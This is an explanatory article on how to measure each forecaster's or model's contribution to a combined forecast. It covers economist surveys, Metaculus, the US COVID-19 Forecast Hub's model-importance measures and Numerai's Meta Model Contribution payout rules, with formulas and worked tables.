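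In the European inflation forecasts, 15 of the 76 economists with at least ten forecasts scored below the uninformed baseline on average but had positive average contributions. Some were useful only in the early years and others only later, which Budescu and Chen attribute to each relying on signals that worked for a while. Still, these 15 contributed an average of 0.04 points, compared with 0.17 for the 20 economists who did well on both measures. Most economists in the survey did either well on both measures or poorly on both.

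The small penalty for straying also favours exaggeration. If the other 19 say 70% about events that happen 85% of the time, a judge who correctly says 85% has an expected contribution of 0.22 points. One who always says 100% is less accurate but has an expected contribution of 0.43, because saying 100% moves the average closer to 85%. A high contribution can therefore reflect overconfidence that offsets the crowd's caution, which matters more if contribution also decides people's pay.

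Another problem is that accuracy scores don't show which forecasters are redundant. Atanasov and Himmelstein imagine 20 equally skilled forecasters, 19 of whom give the same answer while the last gives a very different one. Measuring contribution, unlike measuring accuracy, identifies the one with separate information. If the two answers have unbiased, independent errors of the same typical size, a plain average of all 20 forecasts has 90.5% of one forecaster's expected squared error. Giving each answer half the weight would cut that to 50%.

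Contribution weighting doesn't produce this solution. Removing any one of the 19 lowers the crowd's error slightly, so each has a negative contribution. The model would therefore drop all 19 and keep only the twentieth forecaster, leaving the crowd with that forecaster's full error. This mistake has the same source as the puzzle of Shapley's glove traders, because leave-one-out contribution measures the effect of removing one member, while the model removes many at once.

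### Who moves the Metaculus community prediction

On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, copying is easy because users can see the Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. In *Analysing Individual Contributions to the Metaculus Community Prediction* (2023), Metaculus employee nikos measured how much each user changes it. For each user on each yes-or-no question, nikos deleted all of the user's forecasts, recalculated the Community Prediction over the life of the question, and compared the Brier scores with and without that user. nikos excluded questions with fewer than five forecasters and those where the Community Prediction averaged above 95% or below 5%.

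More than 90% of the contributions changed the Brier score by less than 2%, although one person could occasionally move it by 5% to 10% even among more than a hundred forecasters. The average contribution improved the Community Prediction, even though the average user made it slightly worse. These averages can differ because prolific users count many times in the first and only once in the second, and people who had forecast at least 100 questions usually helped.

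Users with better Brier scores tended to contribute more, but there were many exceptions. Among users whose average Brier score was about 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, roughly as many helped the crowd's forecast as harmed it. A user could also score well while making the crowd's forecast worse. If the community says 97%, a user says 90% and the event happens, the user gets an excellent Brier score of 0.01 but has pulled the crowd's forecast in the wrong direction.

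Forecasts more confident than the community's tended to improve the community forecast, and less confident ones tended to harm it. nikos links this to a known remedy for cautious crowds, which is to push their combined forecast towards 0% or 100%. An exaggerated forecast can also improve a cautious average by pulling it in the right direction, so some of the top contributors may rank highly more because they were bold than because they knew more.

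Entering exactly the current Community Prediction sometimes changed its Brier score by more than 10%, whereas copying a plain average would have no effect. This is probably because the extra entry makes a median slower to move when news arrives. These findings come from plots without statistical tests, and they reflect how Metaculus computes its median as much as they reflect its users.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

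Equal weights use no information from forecasters' track records, but they also contain no estimation error. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* gives this lack of estimation error as the reason for the forecast combination puzzle.

In the earlier Bates and Granger example, with an error correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the worse forecast was 0.29. Equal weights are off by 0.21, which raises the expected squared error by only 7%. A weight estimated from ten past questions is typically off by about 0.26, so it does worse than equal weighting. Estimating the weight starts to beat equal weighting after roughly 15 questions when there is only one weight to estimate, but a crowd of 50 has 49.

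The contribution-weighted model eases this difficulty by estimating only one number per judge. Finding the best weights for the 420 judges on Forecasting ACE would have required estimating error correlations for 87,990 pairs of judges, many of whom had answered very few of the same questions. But the single number is still noisy for a judge with a short record.

In 2014, Mannes and colleagues proposed a simpler compromise called "select crowds", which ranks the judges by past accuracy and gives the top few equal weight. This only requires identifying the better judges from their records, which is much easier than finding the best one or measuring how much better they are.

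Their 2012 draft tested the idea on about 28,000 forecasts of six US economic indicators. Averaging all the economists' forecasts gave an error 21% lower than the average economist's. The reduction was 15% when following the most accurate economist from the previous survey, and 25% when averaging the three most accurate. In 40 sets of laboratory estimates, the top seven judges beat the whole crowd when the ranking used their full records, but no small crowd beat the whole crowd when the ranking used only the previous question.

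The advantage over a plain average can be tiny. In one of their experiments, 80 students chose among 11 economists' forecasts of an interest rate, 24 times in a row. Using all 11 every time would have given an average error of 0.48 percentage points, and using the latest top three would have given 0.47. Only 16 of the students beat the plain average.

Any such ranking is reliable only to the extent that forecasters' accuracy is consistent across questions and over time. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that among 515 Good Judgment forecasters, accuracy on one random half of the questions correlated at 0.75 with accuracy on the other half. But the correlation between a forecaster's rank in one season and the next was only about 0.4.

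### Choosing between the rules

*A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods* (Olsson and Loveday, 2015) compared the rules on US and European surveys of professional forecasters, in 30 trials covering growth, inflation and unemployment over different periods and horizons. The table gives each rule's average squared error as a share of the whole crowd's, so lower is better. The three contribution rules used only the previous quarter's forecasts.

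| Rule | Error relative to the whole crowd | Trials in which it beat the whole crowd |
|---|---:|---:|
| Most accurate judges, full record | 1.01 | 73% |
| Most accurate judges, last four quarters | 0.84 | 87% |
| Positive contributors, contribution weights | 0.96 | 87% |
| Positive contributors, equal weights | 0.89 | 90% |
| Removing judges one at a time and measuring again | 0.74 | 90% |

The last rule starts with all the forecasters and removes the one whose removal most reduces the crowd's past error. It then measures the remaining forecasters again in the smaller crowd, and repeats until no removal helps. This fixes the problem of the 19 identical forecasters, because it would remove 18 of them and then stop, leaving one copy of each answer.

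Contribution was more useful for choosing judges than for weighting them, at least with such a short record. With the full record of European inflation forecasts, contribution weights did better than equal weights among the positive contributors, with a relative error of 0.73 against 0.88. The accuracy rules may have done worse because they picked fewer than three judges on average, while Mannes and colleagues recommend about five. All the gains may also be somewhat overstated, because the result of a forecast for a whole year isn't known one quarter later, and Olsson and Loveday mention no delay to allow for that.

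Equal weights are the sensible default for a group that is new or whose members have answered few questions. Psychological tests can help at that stage, according to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, but past performance predicts accuracy better once there is enough of it. A select crowd suits a large pool whose members clearly differ in skill. Jack Soll, quoted in *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, describes pools of 30, 40 or perhaps 100 people.

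Weighting by contribution has an advantage when the same people regularly answer similar questions and many of them rely on the same information. About 25 resolved questions per judge were enough in the Good Judgment data, but the gains were small in its second-season teams, so it is worth checking the weights against a plain average before relying on them. Budescu and Chen would use past accuracy to choose a single expert, since that expert would have no crowd to contribute to.

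## The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub: measuring what each model added

Epidemic models can build up far longer forecasting records than volunteers who answer a few dozen questions. In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a public archive of short-term forecasts. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes the archive, which holds forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths from more than 90 teams at universities, companies and government agencies. The Hub accepted any method and time-stamped every submission, so nobody could revise a forecast with hindsight. Each week it combined the latest forecasts into a single forecast, called an ensemble, which the CDC published.

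The ensemble was more accurate than any of its members. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models, including the ensemble, on weekly deaths up to October 2021 and measured each against a naive forecast that deaths would stay at the latest week's level. Adjusted for the difficulty of each forecast, the ensemble's error was 39% below the naive forecast's, and the best single model's was 37% below. The ensemble's lead came from consistency, since it finished in the top half more than 75% of the time even though it made the single best forecast less often than any other model.

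A leaderboard of individual models can't show which of them the ensemble owed this to. Kim and colleagues set out to measure it.

### Scoring a forecast that gives a range

Teams that forecast deaths submitted a median and 11 ranges around it, from a narrow one that should contain the true number 10% of the time to a wide one that should contain it 98% of the time. The Hub scored them with the weighted interval score, which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*. Lower scores are better. Each range's score is its width, plus a penalty if the true number falls outside it. The penalty grows with the distance between the number and the range, and grows faster for ranges that should contain the number more often. For an 80% range, it is ten times the distance. The final score is a weighted average of the range scores and the median's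 distance from the true number.

Suppose two forecasters both give a median of 140 deaths, but one gives an 80% range of 100 to 200 and the other a range of 130 to 150. With only that one range each, their scores would be:

| Actual deaths | Wide range | Narrow range |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 150 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| 210 | 36.7 | 64.7 |

Lower scores are better, so a confident forecaster does better than a less confident one when the truth is close to the forecast and much worse when it isn't. The score is proper and is measured in deaths. For a single-number forecast, it is the distance between the forecast and the truth.

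### Two measures of a model's importance

Kim and colleagues built their ensembles by averaging the models' forecasts at each quantile (all the medians, all the upper ends of the 98% ranges, and so on). Their first measure is the leave-one-out contribution, which they call "leave one model out".

The second, "leave all subsets of models out", is a variant of the Shapley value. It takes a model's average marginal contribution to groups of one other model, then to groups of two, and so on up to the group of all the others, and averages these figures:

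$$\phi_i^{*}=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{s=1}^{n-1}\bar{\Delta}_i(s),$$

where $\bar{\Delta}_i(s)$ is model $i$'s average contribution to a group of $s$ others. The Shapley value itself starts at $s=0$ and divides by $n$. Kim and colleagues left out the empty group because it makes no forecast to score.

Advisor A at the clinic contributed an average of 42.88 when it arrived second and 2.14 when it arrived last. The variant takes the mean of these two figures, 22.5. The table also includes B and C.

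| Advisor | Leave-one-out | All subsets, without the empty group | Shapley value, with a default guess of 90 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 2.1 | 22.5 | 43.0 |
| B | 6.1 | 20.5 | 35.0 |
| C | 24.9 | 23.3 | 21.9 |

C moves from last to first because dropping the empty group removes the step at which A earned most of its credit.

The Shapley values add up to the clinic's whole improvement over having no advice, but the variant's scores add up to 66.3, which is one and a half times the advisors' diversity of 44.22. In general, for a plain average and squared error, the variant's scores add up to diversity times $n/(n-1)$. So the variant divides up what the group gained by averaging, compared with relying on a typical member. If three advisors all gave the same excellent forecast, each would score zero under the variant, while the Shapley value would split the credit between them.

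The variant is therefore a reasonable guide for someone who already has at least one forecast and is adding others, but it poorly measures what each advisor's knowledge is worth to someone who has none. This problem is smaller in larger groups, where the missing step has less weight.

### Four sources of importance

For single-number forecasts and squared error, Kim and colleagues split the leave-one-out contribution into four terms. If $e_i$ is model $i$'s error, its contribution is

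$$-\frac{e_i^2}{n^2}\;-\;\frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{j\neq i}e_ie_j\;+\;c\sum_{j\neq i}e_j^2\;+\;2c\sum_{\substack{j<k\\ j,k\neq i}}e_je_k,\qquad c=\frac{2n-1}{[n(n-1)]^2}.$$

From left to right, the terms are:

- the model's own error, which always counts against it;
- its overlap with the others, which counts against it when they err in the same direction and for it when they err in opposite directions;
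- the others' own errors, which leave more room for improvement;
- the overlap among the others, which is positive when they share a mistake that an outsider might correct.

The clinic's advisors had errors of −4, −6 and +9, which give these figures:

| Advisor | Own error | Overlap with others | Others' errors | Overlap among others | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | −1.8 | 2.7 | 16.3 | −15.0 | 2.1 |
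| B | −4.0 | 6.7 | 13.5 | −10.0 | 6.1 |
| C | −9.0 | 20.0 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 24.9 |

C loses the most from its own error but gains more than twice as much by offsetting the errors of A and B. A has the smallest error, but B and C already offset each other, so the last two terms nearly cancel and A can improve little.

The weighted interval score has no such exact formula, so Kim and colleagues used simulations to check whether the same logic holds. They fixed two forecasters whose predictions were too low by 1 and by 0.5, and varied the bias of a third. While the third forecaster was also too low, the least biased of the three was the most important. When the third was slightly too high, it became the most important. When it was too high by more than 2, the forecaster who was too low by 1 became the most important, because its low predictions helped offset the third's high ones. The pattern was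 similar for single numbers and full distributions.

Another simulation varied how uncertain the third forecaster claimed to be. The outcomes had a standard deviation of 1, and the first two forecasters were overconfident, with stated standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.7. The third forecaster was the most important when it stated a standard deviation between 0.7 and about 2.4, and the ensemble's spread was exactly right when it stated 1.8. An honest forecaster would have stated 1, so a forecaster rewarded for its contribution would do better here by exaggerating its uncertainty.

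### Massachusetts, Christmas 2021

On November 27, 2021, nine models forecast the number of COVID-19 deaths in Massachusetts in the week ending December 25. CovidAnalytics-DELPHI had the worst score of the nine, at 123.4, compared with 20.4 for Karlen-pypm. DELPHI's forecast was far too high and the other eight were too low, so averaging it in moved the ensemble's median towards the true number. DELPHI was the only model whose removal would have dropped the median below 150, which made it the most important of the nine by leave-one-out contribution, despite its score.

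This was an exception even in Massachusetts. Over all of 2021, the models that were more accurate on average also tended to contribute more.

DELPHI's earlier record gives little reason to think that it contained information the other models lacked. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* found that DELPHI's error up to October 2021 was only 1% below the naive forecast's. It also found that the models generally lost more points for forecasting too low than for forecasting too high. In such a group, a model that always forecasts high could receive credit for months without containing any information about the epidemic.

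The credit would be justified, because including the model would improve the ensemble. But the Hub's organizers could get much of the same benefit by shifting the ensemble upwards whenever its past forecasts had tended to be too low. After that correction, a model whose only merit was its upward bias would lose its importance, while one that had predicted a surge would keep it.

### Ten models over 109 weeks

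For a broader comparison, Kim and colleagues used the ten individual models that had submitted more than 90% of the possible forecasts of deaths from November 2020 to November 2022. The forecasts covered all 50 states, one to four weeks ahead. In the table, lower interval scores and higher contributions are better.

| Model | Interval score | All-subsets contribution | Leave-one-out contribution |
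|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BPagano-RtDriven | 40.2 | 2.81 | 0.71 |
| Karlen-pypm | 41.2 | 3.11 | 0.92 |
| GT-DeepCOVID | 42.8 | 1.87 | 0.17 |
| MOBS-GLEAM_COVID | 45.8 | 1.06 | −0.21 |
| CU-select | 47.3 | 1.64 | 0.24 |
| RobertWalraven-ESG | 49.8 | 0.94 | −0.09 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 51.7 | 1.23 | 0.21 |
| COVIDhub-baseline | 52.1 | 0.10 | −0.62 |
| UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM | 52.6 | −0.13 | −0.70 |
| PSI-DRAFT | 71.7 | −1.94 | −1.00 |

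The models' accuracy and importance rankings mostly agree. The accuracy ranking has a correlation of 0.93 with the ranking by all-subsets contribution and 0.83 with the ranking by leave-one-out contribution. Accuracy alone would have been enough to identify the two models that contributed most and the three that contributed least. It was a less reliable guide to the models in the middle. MOBS-GLEAM_COVID was fourth in accuracy but made the full ensemble slightly worse, while USC-SI_kJalpha was seventh and made it slightly better.

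Three models, including the Hub's naive baseline, have a positive all-subsets contribution and a negative leave-one-out contribution. Almost any reasonable model can improve a small group's average a lot, because the members' errors have not cancelled out much. With nine models in the average, most of that cancelling has already happened, so a tenth that is slightly worse than the rest mainly adds its own error.

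A simple example shows how the sign can change. Suppose nine models have errors with a standard deviation of 1, a tenth has errors with a standard deviation of 1.1, and every pair of models has an error correlation of 0.5. When the tenth model joins one other, the expected squared error falls by 17%. When it joins four others, the error barely changes, and when it joins all nine, the error rises by 1%. Its all-subsets contribution is positive because the large gains in small groups outweigh the small losses in big ones, even though adding it to a hub that already has the other nine would increase the expected error.

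Small groups also make the all-subsets measure less stable. In the Massachusetts data, a model's contribution often varied widely from one small group to another, but changed little when only one or two models were missing from the full set. Some weeks count far more than others because the scores are in deaths. The variance of the nine models' leave-one-out contributions in Massachusetts ranged from 0.03 to 387 across the weeks of 2021, so a few weeks with large differences between models can determine a model's average.

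The measure also becomes impractical for a large hub because each extra model doubles the number of groups. In a typical week, about 37 models forecast deaths for the Hub, and 37 models can form about 137 billion groups.

### What to do about missing forecasts

BPagano-RtDriven is the most accurate model in the table, but Karlen-pypm is the most important. This difference comes largely from missing forecasts. BPagano-RtDriven submitted every forecast, while Karlen-pypm missed 6.4%. For each one it missed, Kim and colleagues gave it the worst score that any model had earned on the same task.

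They also tried two gentler ways of handling missing forecasts. Leaving them out improved Karlen-pypm's interval score to 33.1, far ahead of BPagano-RtDriven's 40.2. Filling the gaps with average scores gave Karlen-pypm 35.5. Karlen-pypm was then first on all three measures. Leaving forecasts out can make a model that skips the difficult weeks look better than it is. But the evaluation up to October 2021 adjusted for difficulty, and it also put Karlen-pypm well ahead, with an error 36% below the naive forecast's, compared with 23% below for BPagano-RtDriven. Karlen-pypm was probably both the most accurate and the most important of the ten.

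The reversal between MOBS-GLEAM_COVID and USC-SI_kJalpha is more robust, but only on the leave-one-out measure, where USC-SI_kJalpha stays ahead under all three treatments. On the all-subsets measure, its lead disappears under the two gentler treatments. It would also disappear if the naive baseline replaced the empty group, which would give MOBS-GLEAM_COVID about 1.6 and USC-SI_kJalpha about 1.1. The accuracy gap between the two models may also not be stable, since they were about equally accurate in the evaluation that ended in October 2021.

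The treatment of late or missing submissions can also affect whether a model looks harmful. MOBS-GLEAM_COVID and RobertWalraven-ESG have negative figures in the table, but their leave-one-out contributions are slightly positive under the gentler treatments. A hub that removed them because of the negative figures would be penalizing them for late or missing submissions rather than for the quality of their forecasts, though that may be a sensible policy.

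In a short record, a single missing forecast can reverse the ranking of models. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with three influenza models and four forecasting tasks, from which they deleted two forecasts. PSI-DICE has the highest average leave-one-out contribution, 37.2, if the average skips its missing forecast. Assigning that forecast the worst score instead lowers the average to −17.6.

### From a plain average to the CDC's ensemble

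These contributions are all to a plain average, but the CDC's published forecasts combined the models differently. As of May 2022, according to Cramer and colleagues, the CDC's forecast of deaths was a weighted median of the ten models with the best interval scores over the previous 12 weeks. Outliers shift a median less than a plain average, so a model like PSI-DRAFT probably did less damage in practice than the table suggests. A model outside the top ten had no effect on that week's forecast, even if it would have offset the others' errors.

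The CDC was thus using standalone accuracy to choose the members of a group. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested that approach on US forecasts of influenza and COVID-19 in *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles*. For each group size, they picked the models that had been most accurate individually and the combination that had been most accurate as an ensemble, then compared the two on later data. The combination chosen as an ensemble did better for 89.8% of the group sizes, and its forecasts were 6.1% better on average. It also beat a random group of the same size 87.9% of the time, while the individually best models did so only 63% of the time.

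Fox and colleagues scored whole combinations of models instead of adding up individual contributions, which avoids the mistake of removing several interchangeable models at once. An ensemble of four models chosen this way did about as well as the Hub's published ensemble of all submissions.

*The influence of ensemble size and composition on the performance* (Becker, Sherratt and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result for individual accuracy in forecasts of cases and deaths in five European countries. Ensembles of the 3, 5, 8 or 10 models with the best scores over the previous four weeks were no better overall than a median of every available model. Four weeks is a short record, and Becker and colleagues did not test selection by contribution. They also tested diversity, measured by the type of model and by the distance between forecasts, but neither measure had a clear relationship with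 the ensemble's accuracy. A hub therefore can't use disagreement between models as a substitute for measuring their contributions. Adding models helped most up to about four. It also made the choice of models matter less, because large ensembles differed little from one another.

### Software for other hubs

In July 2026 Kim and colleagues released their *modelimportance* software for the statistical language R. It lets a hub's organizers measure contribution under a median as well as a plain average, so the scoring can more closely match how the hub combines forecasts. It also works with the data format that 31 forecasting hubs shared as of March 2026. The all-subsets measure is still slow. It took over 20 minutes on an ordinary computer to score more than 12 models on five forecasting tasks, whereas leave-one-out was practical with 100 models.

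The software's default settings differ from those used in the ten-model comparison. According to the manual, *Measuring Contributions of Component Models to Ensemble Forecast Accuracy* (Kim, Shandross and colleagues, 2026), the software calculates leave-one-out contributions and skips missing forecasts unless the user chooses otherwise. If the user chooses the all-subsets measure, the default gives every group the same weight, while the Shapley-type version gives every group size the same weight. With ten models, groups of four or five others get 49% of the total weight under the default and 22% under the Shapley-type version. The full group of nine others gets 0.2% under the default and 11% under the Shapley-type version. To reproduce the all-subsets column of the ten-model comparison, a user has to select the Shapley-type weights and the worst-score treatment of missing forecasts.

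## Numerai: paying for contribution

Kim and colleagues measured the epidemic models' contributions after the fact, so no team could change its forecasts to raise its score. Numerai, a San Francisco hedge fund, pays outside modellers for their contribution, and these modellers have had years to study the pay rules and adapt to them. The fund manages more than $900 million, up from about $540 million a year earlier, according to Hedgeweek's *Numerai AUM surges towards $1bn as AI hedge fund prepares soft-close*.

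Anyone can train a model on Numerai's stock-market data and submit a prediction for each stock. Numerai averages the submissions into one set of predictions, which it calls the Meta Model. An optimizer then turns the Meta Model into a portfolio that stays within hundreds of risk limits.

A submission's weight in the average is its stake, the amount of NMR (Numerai's cryptocurrency) that its author risks on it. If the submission later gets a positive score, the author receives more NMR, and if the score is negative, Numerai destroys ("burns") part of the stake. Models without a stake also get scores, but they have zero weight in the Meta Model, according to Numerai's *Staking*.

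The pay rule therefore also affects which models the fund trades on. Many modellers leave their winnings in their stakes, so models that score well gain weight in the Meta Model and models that score badly lose it. If the score rewards the wrong thing, weight shifts to the wrong models and the fund trades on their predictions.

### From leave-one-out to residuals

In early 2020, Numerai still based payouts on accuracy, measured as the correlation between a model's predictions and a target derived from later stock returns. That year it also tested a second score, Meta Model Contribution (MMC), without basing payouts on it. The first version of MMC was each modeller's leave-one-out contribution to the stake-weighted average.

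During the trial, Numerai devised a different formula that it hoped would push modellers more directly to improve the fund's performance. The new formula, described in *MMC(2)*, subtracts from each submission whatever the Meta Model can already account for and scores the residual against the target. An exact copy of the Meta Model therefore scores zero. Numerai compared submissions with Meta Models built from random subsets of the modellers, which kept very large stakers from being penalised for agreeing with an average they dominated.

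The first payouts on MMC, in May 2020, had another purpose, which was to make modellers' earnings steadier. Even the best modellers had big swings in their earnings, because most models did badly in the same weeks. In *MMC Payouts and Other Tweaks*, Numerai divided each modeller's average score by how much that score varied from round to round. For one leading model, the ratio was 0.56 on correlation and 1.26 on MMC. Numerai doubled the MMC payouts, since they were less risky, and let modellers choose which score to be paid on. Of the top 100 modellers, 84 would have earned more on MMC, compared with 37 of those ranked 200 to 300. These figures come from past rounds, when nobody yet had a reason to build a model for MMC.

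### True Contribution

MMC measured a model's effect on the Meta Model's predictions, but the fund earns its returns from the portfolio. The optimizer limits how much the portfolio can depend on any one feature of the data, such as a measure of a company's value. A model that relied heavily on a few features could earn large payouts for predictions that had little effect on the portfolio.

Numerai's answer was True Contribution (TC), on which it began paying in April 2022. The first draft was again a leave-one-out score, this time applied to the portfolio's returns. Numerai's *True Contribution Details* lists four faults in this draft:

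- A modeller's score depended heavily on the size of their stake, so identical predictions could get different scores.
- Modellers without a stake always scored zero, so Numerai couldn't tell whether their models were any good.
- Modellers with small stakes always scored close to zero.
- The optimizer started from the fund's current holdings and limited how much it could trade, so scores depended on past portfolios that modellers could neither see nor control.

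The first three faults come from the same source. When a stake is small, removing it changes the return by roughly the stake multiplied by the return's sensitivity to that stake. Numerai therefore decided to score the sensitivity itself. If $R$ is the portfolio's return and $s_i$ is modeller $i$'s stake, the score is the gradient

$$\text{TC}_i=\frac{\partial R}{\partial s_i},$$

the rate at which the return would change if the stake grew slightly. Two identical submissions have the same gradient whatever their stakes, and a submission with no stake has one too. To fix the fourth fault, Numerai calculated TC on a hypothetical portfolio that the optimizer could build from scratch.

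Recent software made it possible to calculate every modeller's gradient through the optimizer from a single optimization. Numerai repeated the calculation 100 times, each time setting a random half of the stakes to zero, and averaged the results. Repeating the whole procedure with different random choices gave scores that correlated at 99.5%.

Numerai then found that the best predictor of TC among its other measures was a model's correlation with the target after removing everything the data's features explained linearly. Ordinary correlation with the target added little once the other measures were known, so by this test accuracy alone had been a poor guide to which models helped the portfolio.

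### The return to Meta Model Contribution

Modellers could not calculate TC themselves, because it depended on the optimizer and on everyone else's predictions. One participant thought this was an advantage, because nobody could overfit a model to past TC scores. But Numerai came to see the secrecy as a weakness. It ran two funds with different optimizer settings, which changed from time to time, so TC would have needed constant revision to stay accurate.

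The larger problem was that TC was optional. Numerai wrote in *Changing Scoring & Payouts Again To MMC Only* that many of the largest stakers had persistently negative TC in 2023 but lost almost nothing because they had chosen to be paid on correlation. The average stake returned 30.65% in a year when the Meta Model and the fund did poorly. One participant calculated that the 20 largest stakes made up half of the Meta Model, and that accounts with below-average results held about three quarters of that half.

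Numerai had also restricted TC that October. *Stake multiplier updates starting round 589* capped TC's multiplier at 1, which cut many modellers' exposure to it by at least half, and allowed TC only alongside a double payout on correlation. Soon afterwards Numerai announced that it would pay on MMC alone. Participants objected that everyone would keep retraining their models to supply whatever the Meta Model currently lacked, and that stakes would become so risky that even good modellers could go broke.

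The rule that took effect on January 2, 2024 kept some pay for accuracy. Each unit of stake earned 0.5 times the correlation score plus 2 times MMC, and both were mandatory. Numerai gave three reasons for bringing MMC back: it varied less than TC, modellers could calculate it themselves, and the fund had performed most steadily when pay was based on it. The fund's steadier performance is weak evidence for the pay rule, because Numerai had changed its data, target and optimizer over the same years. But Numerai also planned to use a new target that built in most of the optimizer's adjustments, which dealt with the main reason for introducing TC.

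The weights have changed three times since:

| Rounds opening from | Weight on correlation | Weight on contribution |
|---|---:|---:|
| January 2, 2024 | 0.5 | 2 |
| January 1, 2026 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| August 28, 2026 | 3 | 15 |
| November 6, 2026 | 8 | 32 |

Numerai (2026) introduced the January 2026 weights together with a new target. The jump in August is smaller than it looks because the staking system changed too. A round opens every trading day and takes weeks to resolve, and a modeller's whole stake used to back as many as 24 rounds at once. *What is Atomic Blockchain Staking?* describes the new system, in which every round needs its own NMR. Predictions now cover 60 trading days, so 64 rounds overlap, and someone with 64 NMR stakes 1 NMR on each.

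The November rule replaced both scores with versions that first remove known risks from the predictions. Numerai's *Scoring* calls them neutral correlation and neutral MMC. A model that scores 0.02 on neutral correlation and 0.005 on neutral MMC now earns 8 × 0.02 plus 32 × 0.005, which is 32% of the round's stake. A modeller can earn at most 200% of that stake and lose at most 100%.

Numerai (2026) announced the same change for Signals, a sister contest in which modellers bring their own data, aiming to reduce long runs of negative scores. It also introduced a penalty for predictions that change too quickly for a large fund to trade on, and this penalty was due to reach the main contest on November 14. If a model's neutralized predictions have an average correlation of 0.8 with its recent ones, the modeller keeps only 54% of any positive payout.

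### How the formula works

The neutral version adds a step at the start, but the core of MMC is the same as in 2024. Let $p$ be a model's predictions, $m$ the Meta Model's and $y$ the target, all rescaled to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Write $\rho_{pm}$ for the correlation between $p$ and $m$, and so on. The part of $p$ that the Meta Model explains is $\rho_{pm}m$. Subtracting it and taking the covariance of the rest with the target gives

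$$\text{MMC}=\operatorname{cov}(p-\rho_{pm}m,\;y)=\rho_{py}-\rho_{pm}\,\rho_{my}.$$

(The code in Numerai's *Meta Model Contribution (MMC)* doesn't rescale the target, so published scores equal this figure times the target's standard deviation. That factor is the same for every model in a round.)

Suppose the Meta Model has a correlation of 0.03 with the target. Correlations with stock returns are usually small, but a fund that trades thousands of stocks can profit from them.

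| Model | Correlation with target | Correlation with Meta Model | MMC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.03 − 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.003 |
| Second | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.02 − 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.014 |

The first model is as accurate as the whole Meta Model but mostly repeats it. The second is less accurate but contributes nearly five times as much. If contribution counts four times as much as correlation, as it did in 2024 and does again now, the second model earns 81% more.

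The formula also answers a question that Numerai's founder, Richard Craib, asked before the change in 2024: how much would the Meta Model's correlation with the target change if a model's stake grew by a small amount? If we add a small amount $\varepsilon$ of $p$ to the Meta Model, its correlation with the target becomes

$$\frac{\rho_{my}+\varepsilon\rho_{py}}{\sqrt{1+2\varepsilon\rho_{pm}+\varepsilon^2}},$$

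and the derivative at $\varepsilon=0$ is exactly $\rho_{py}-\rho_{pm}\rho_{my}$. So MMC is a gradient like TC, except that it measures the effect on the Meta Model's accuracy instead of the portfolio's return.

### Useful models that earn nothing

A gradient shows whether the fund should give a model more weight, which can be very different from how much the model already helps. Suppose most of the stake is on models that make identical predictions, which have a correlation of 0.03 with the target. The rest is on a second signal that has a correlation of 0.02 with the target and is uncorrelated with those predictions.

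| Share of stake on the second signal | Meta Model's correlation with target | Second signal's MMC |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0.0300 | 0.0200 |
| 1% | 0.0302 | 0.0197 |
| 20% | 0.0340 | 0.0118 |
| 40% | 0.0361 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.0354 | −0.0050 |

At 40%, the second signal has its best possible weight. The Meta Model is 20% more accurate with it than without it, but its MMC is zero because giving it slightly more weight would not help.

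If the Meta Model is exactly the stake-weighted average of the submissions, the stake-weighted average of everyone's MMC is also always zero, however well the group does, because subtracting the Meta Model from itself leaves nothing. Shapley values, by contrast, add up to everything the group achieved. When the second signal has 20% of the stake, its MMC of 0.0118 balances the −0.0029 on the other 80%. Paying on MMC alone would therefore have moved NMR between modellers without paying them anything overall, apart from the effect of caps. The payment for correlation lets the group as a whole earn something when the Meta Model does well.

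Participants noticed this. In the forum thread *MMC staking starts Jan 2, 2024*, one pointed out that if the Meta Model ever predicted the target perfectly, every model in it would have an MMC of zero. Numerai needs new predictions from the same people every round, so the participant argued that it should pay for building the Meta Model as well as improving it, and that paying 0.5 times correlation was too little. Numerai replied that a model with a positive correlation and no MMC only provides what the fund already has from others. That is true of any single redundant model but not of all of them together, the same problem as with Shapley's glove traders.

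Another complaint was that the Meta Model already includes the model being scored. Numerai answered that most stakes are too small for this to matter, and that leaving each model out would require predictions that other modellers can't see, so they couldn't calculate the score themselves. The table shows that a model with 1% of the stake loses hardly any MMC, which supports the first point, but a model with 20% loses about 40% of its MMC. Numerai had earlier used random subsets, which reduced this effect, but the 2024 version dropped them.

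### When the Meta Model is wrong

In some rounds the Meta Model's correlation with the target is negative, and subtracting $\rho_{pm}\rho_{my}$ then raises the score of any model that resembles it. The forum thread *MMC Calculation "Punishes" Originality During Meta-Model Burns* gives an example in which the Meta Model and two other models all have a correlation of −0.01 with the target. One is nearly a copy of the Meta Model and gets an MMC of about zero, while the other is unrelated to it and gets −0.01, even though both predicted equally badly.

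A participant called wigglemuse submitted a model along with its exact opposite, which ranked the stocks in reverse. In one bad round, the model had a correlation of −0.0151 with the target but an MMC of +0.0027. The opposite model's predictions were in the right direction, with a correlation of +0.0151, but its MMC was −0.0027.

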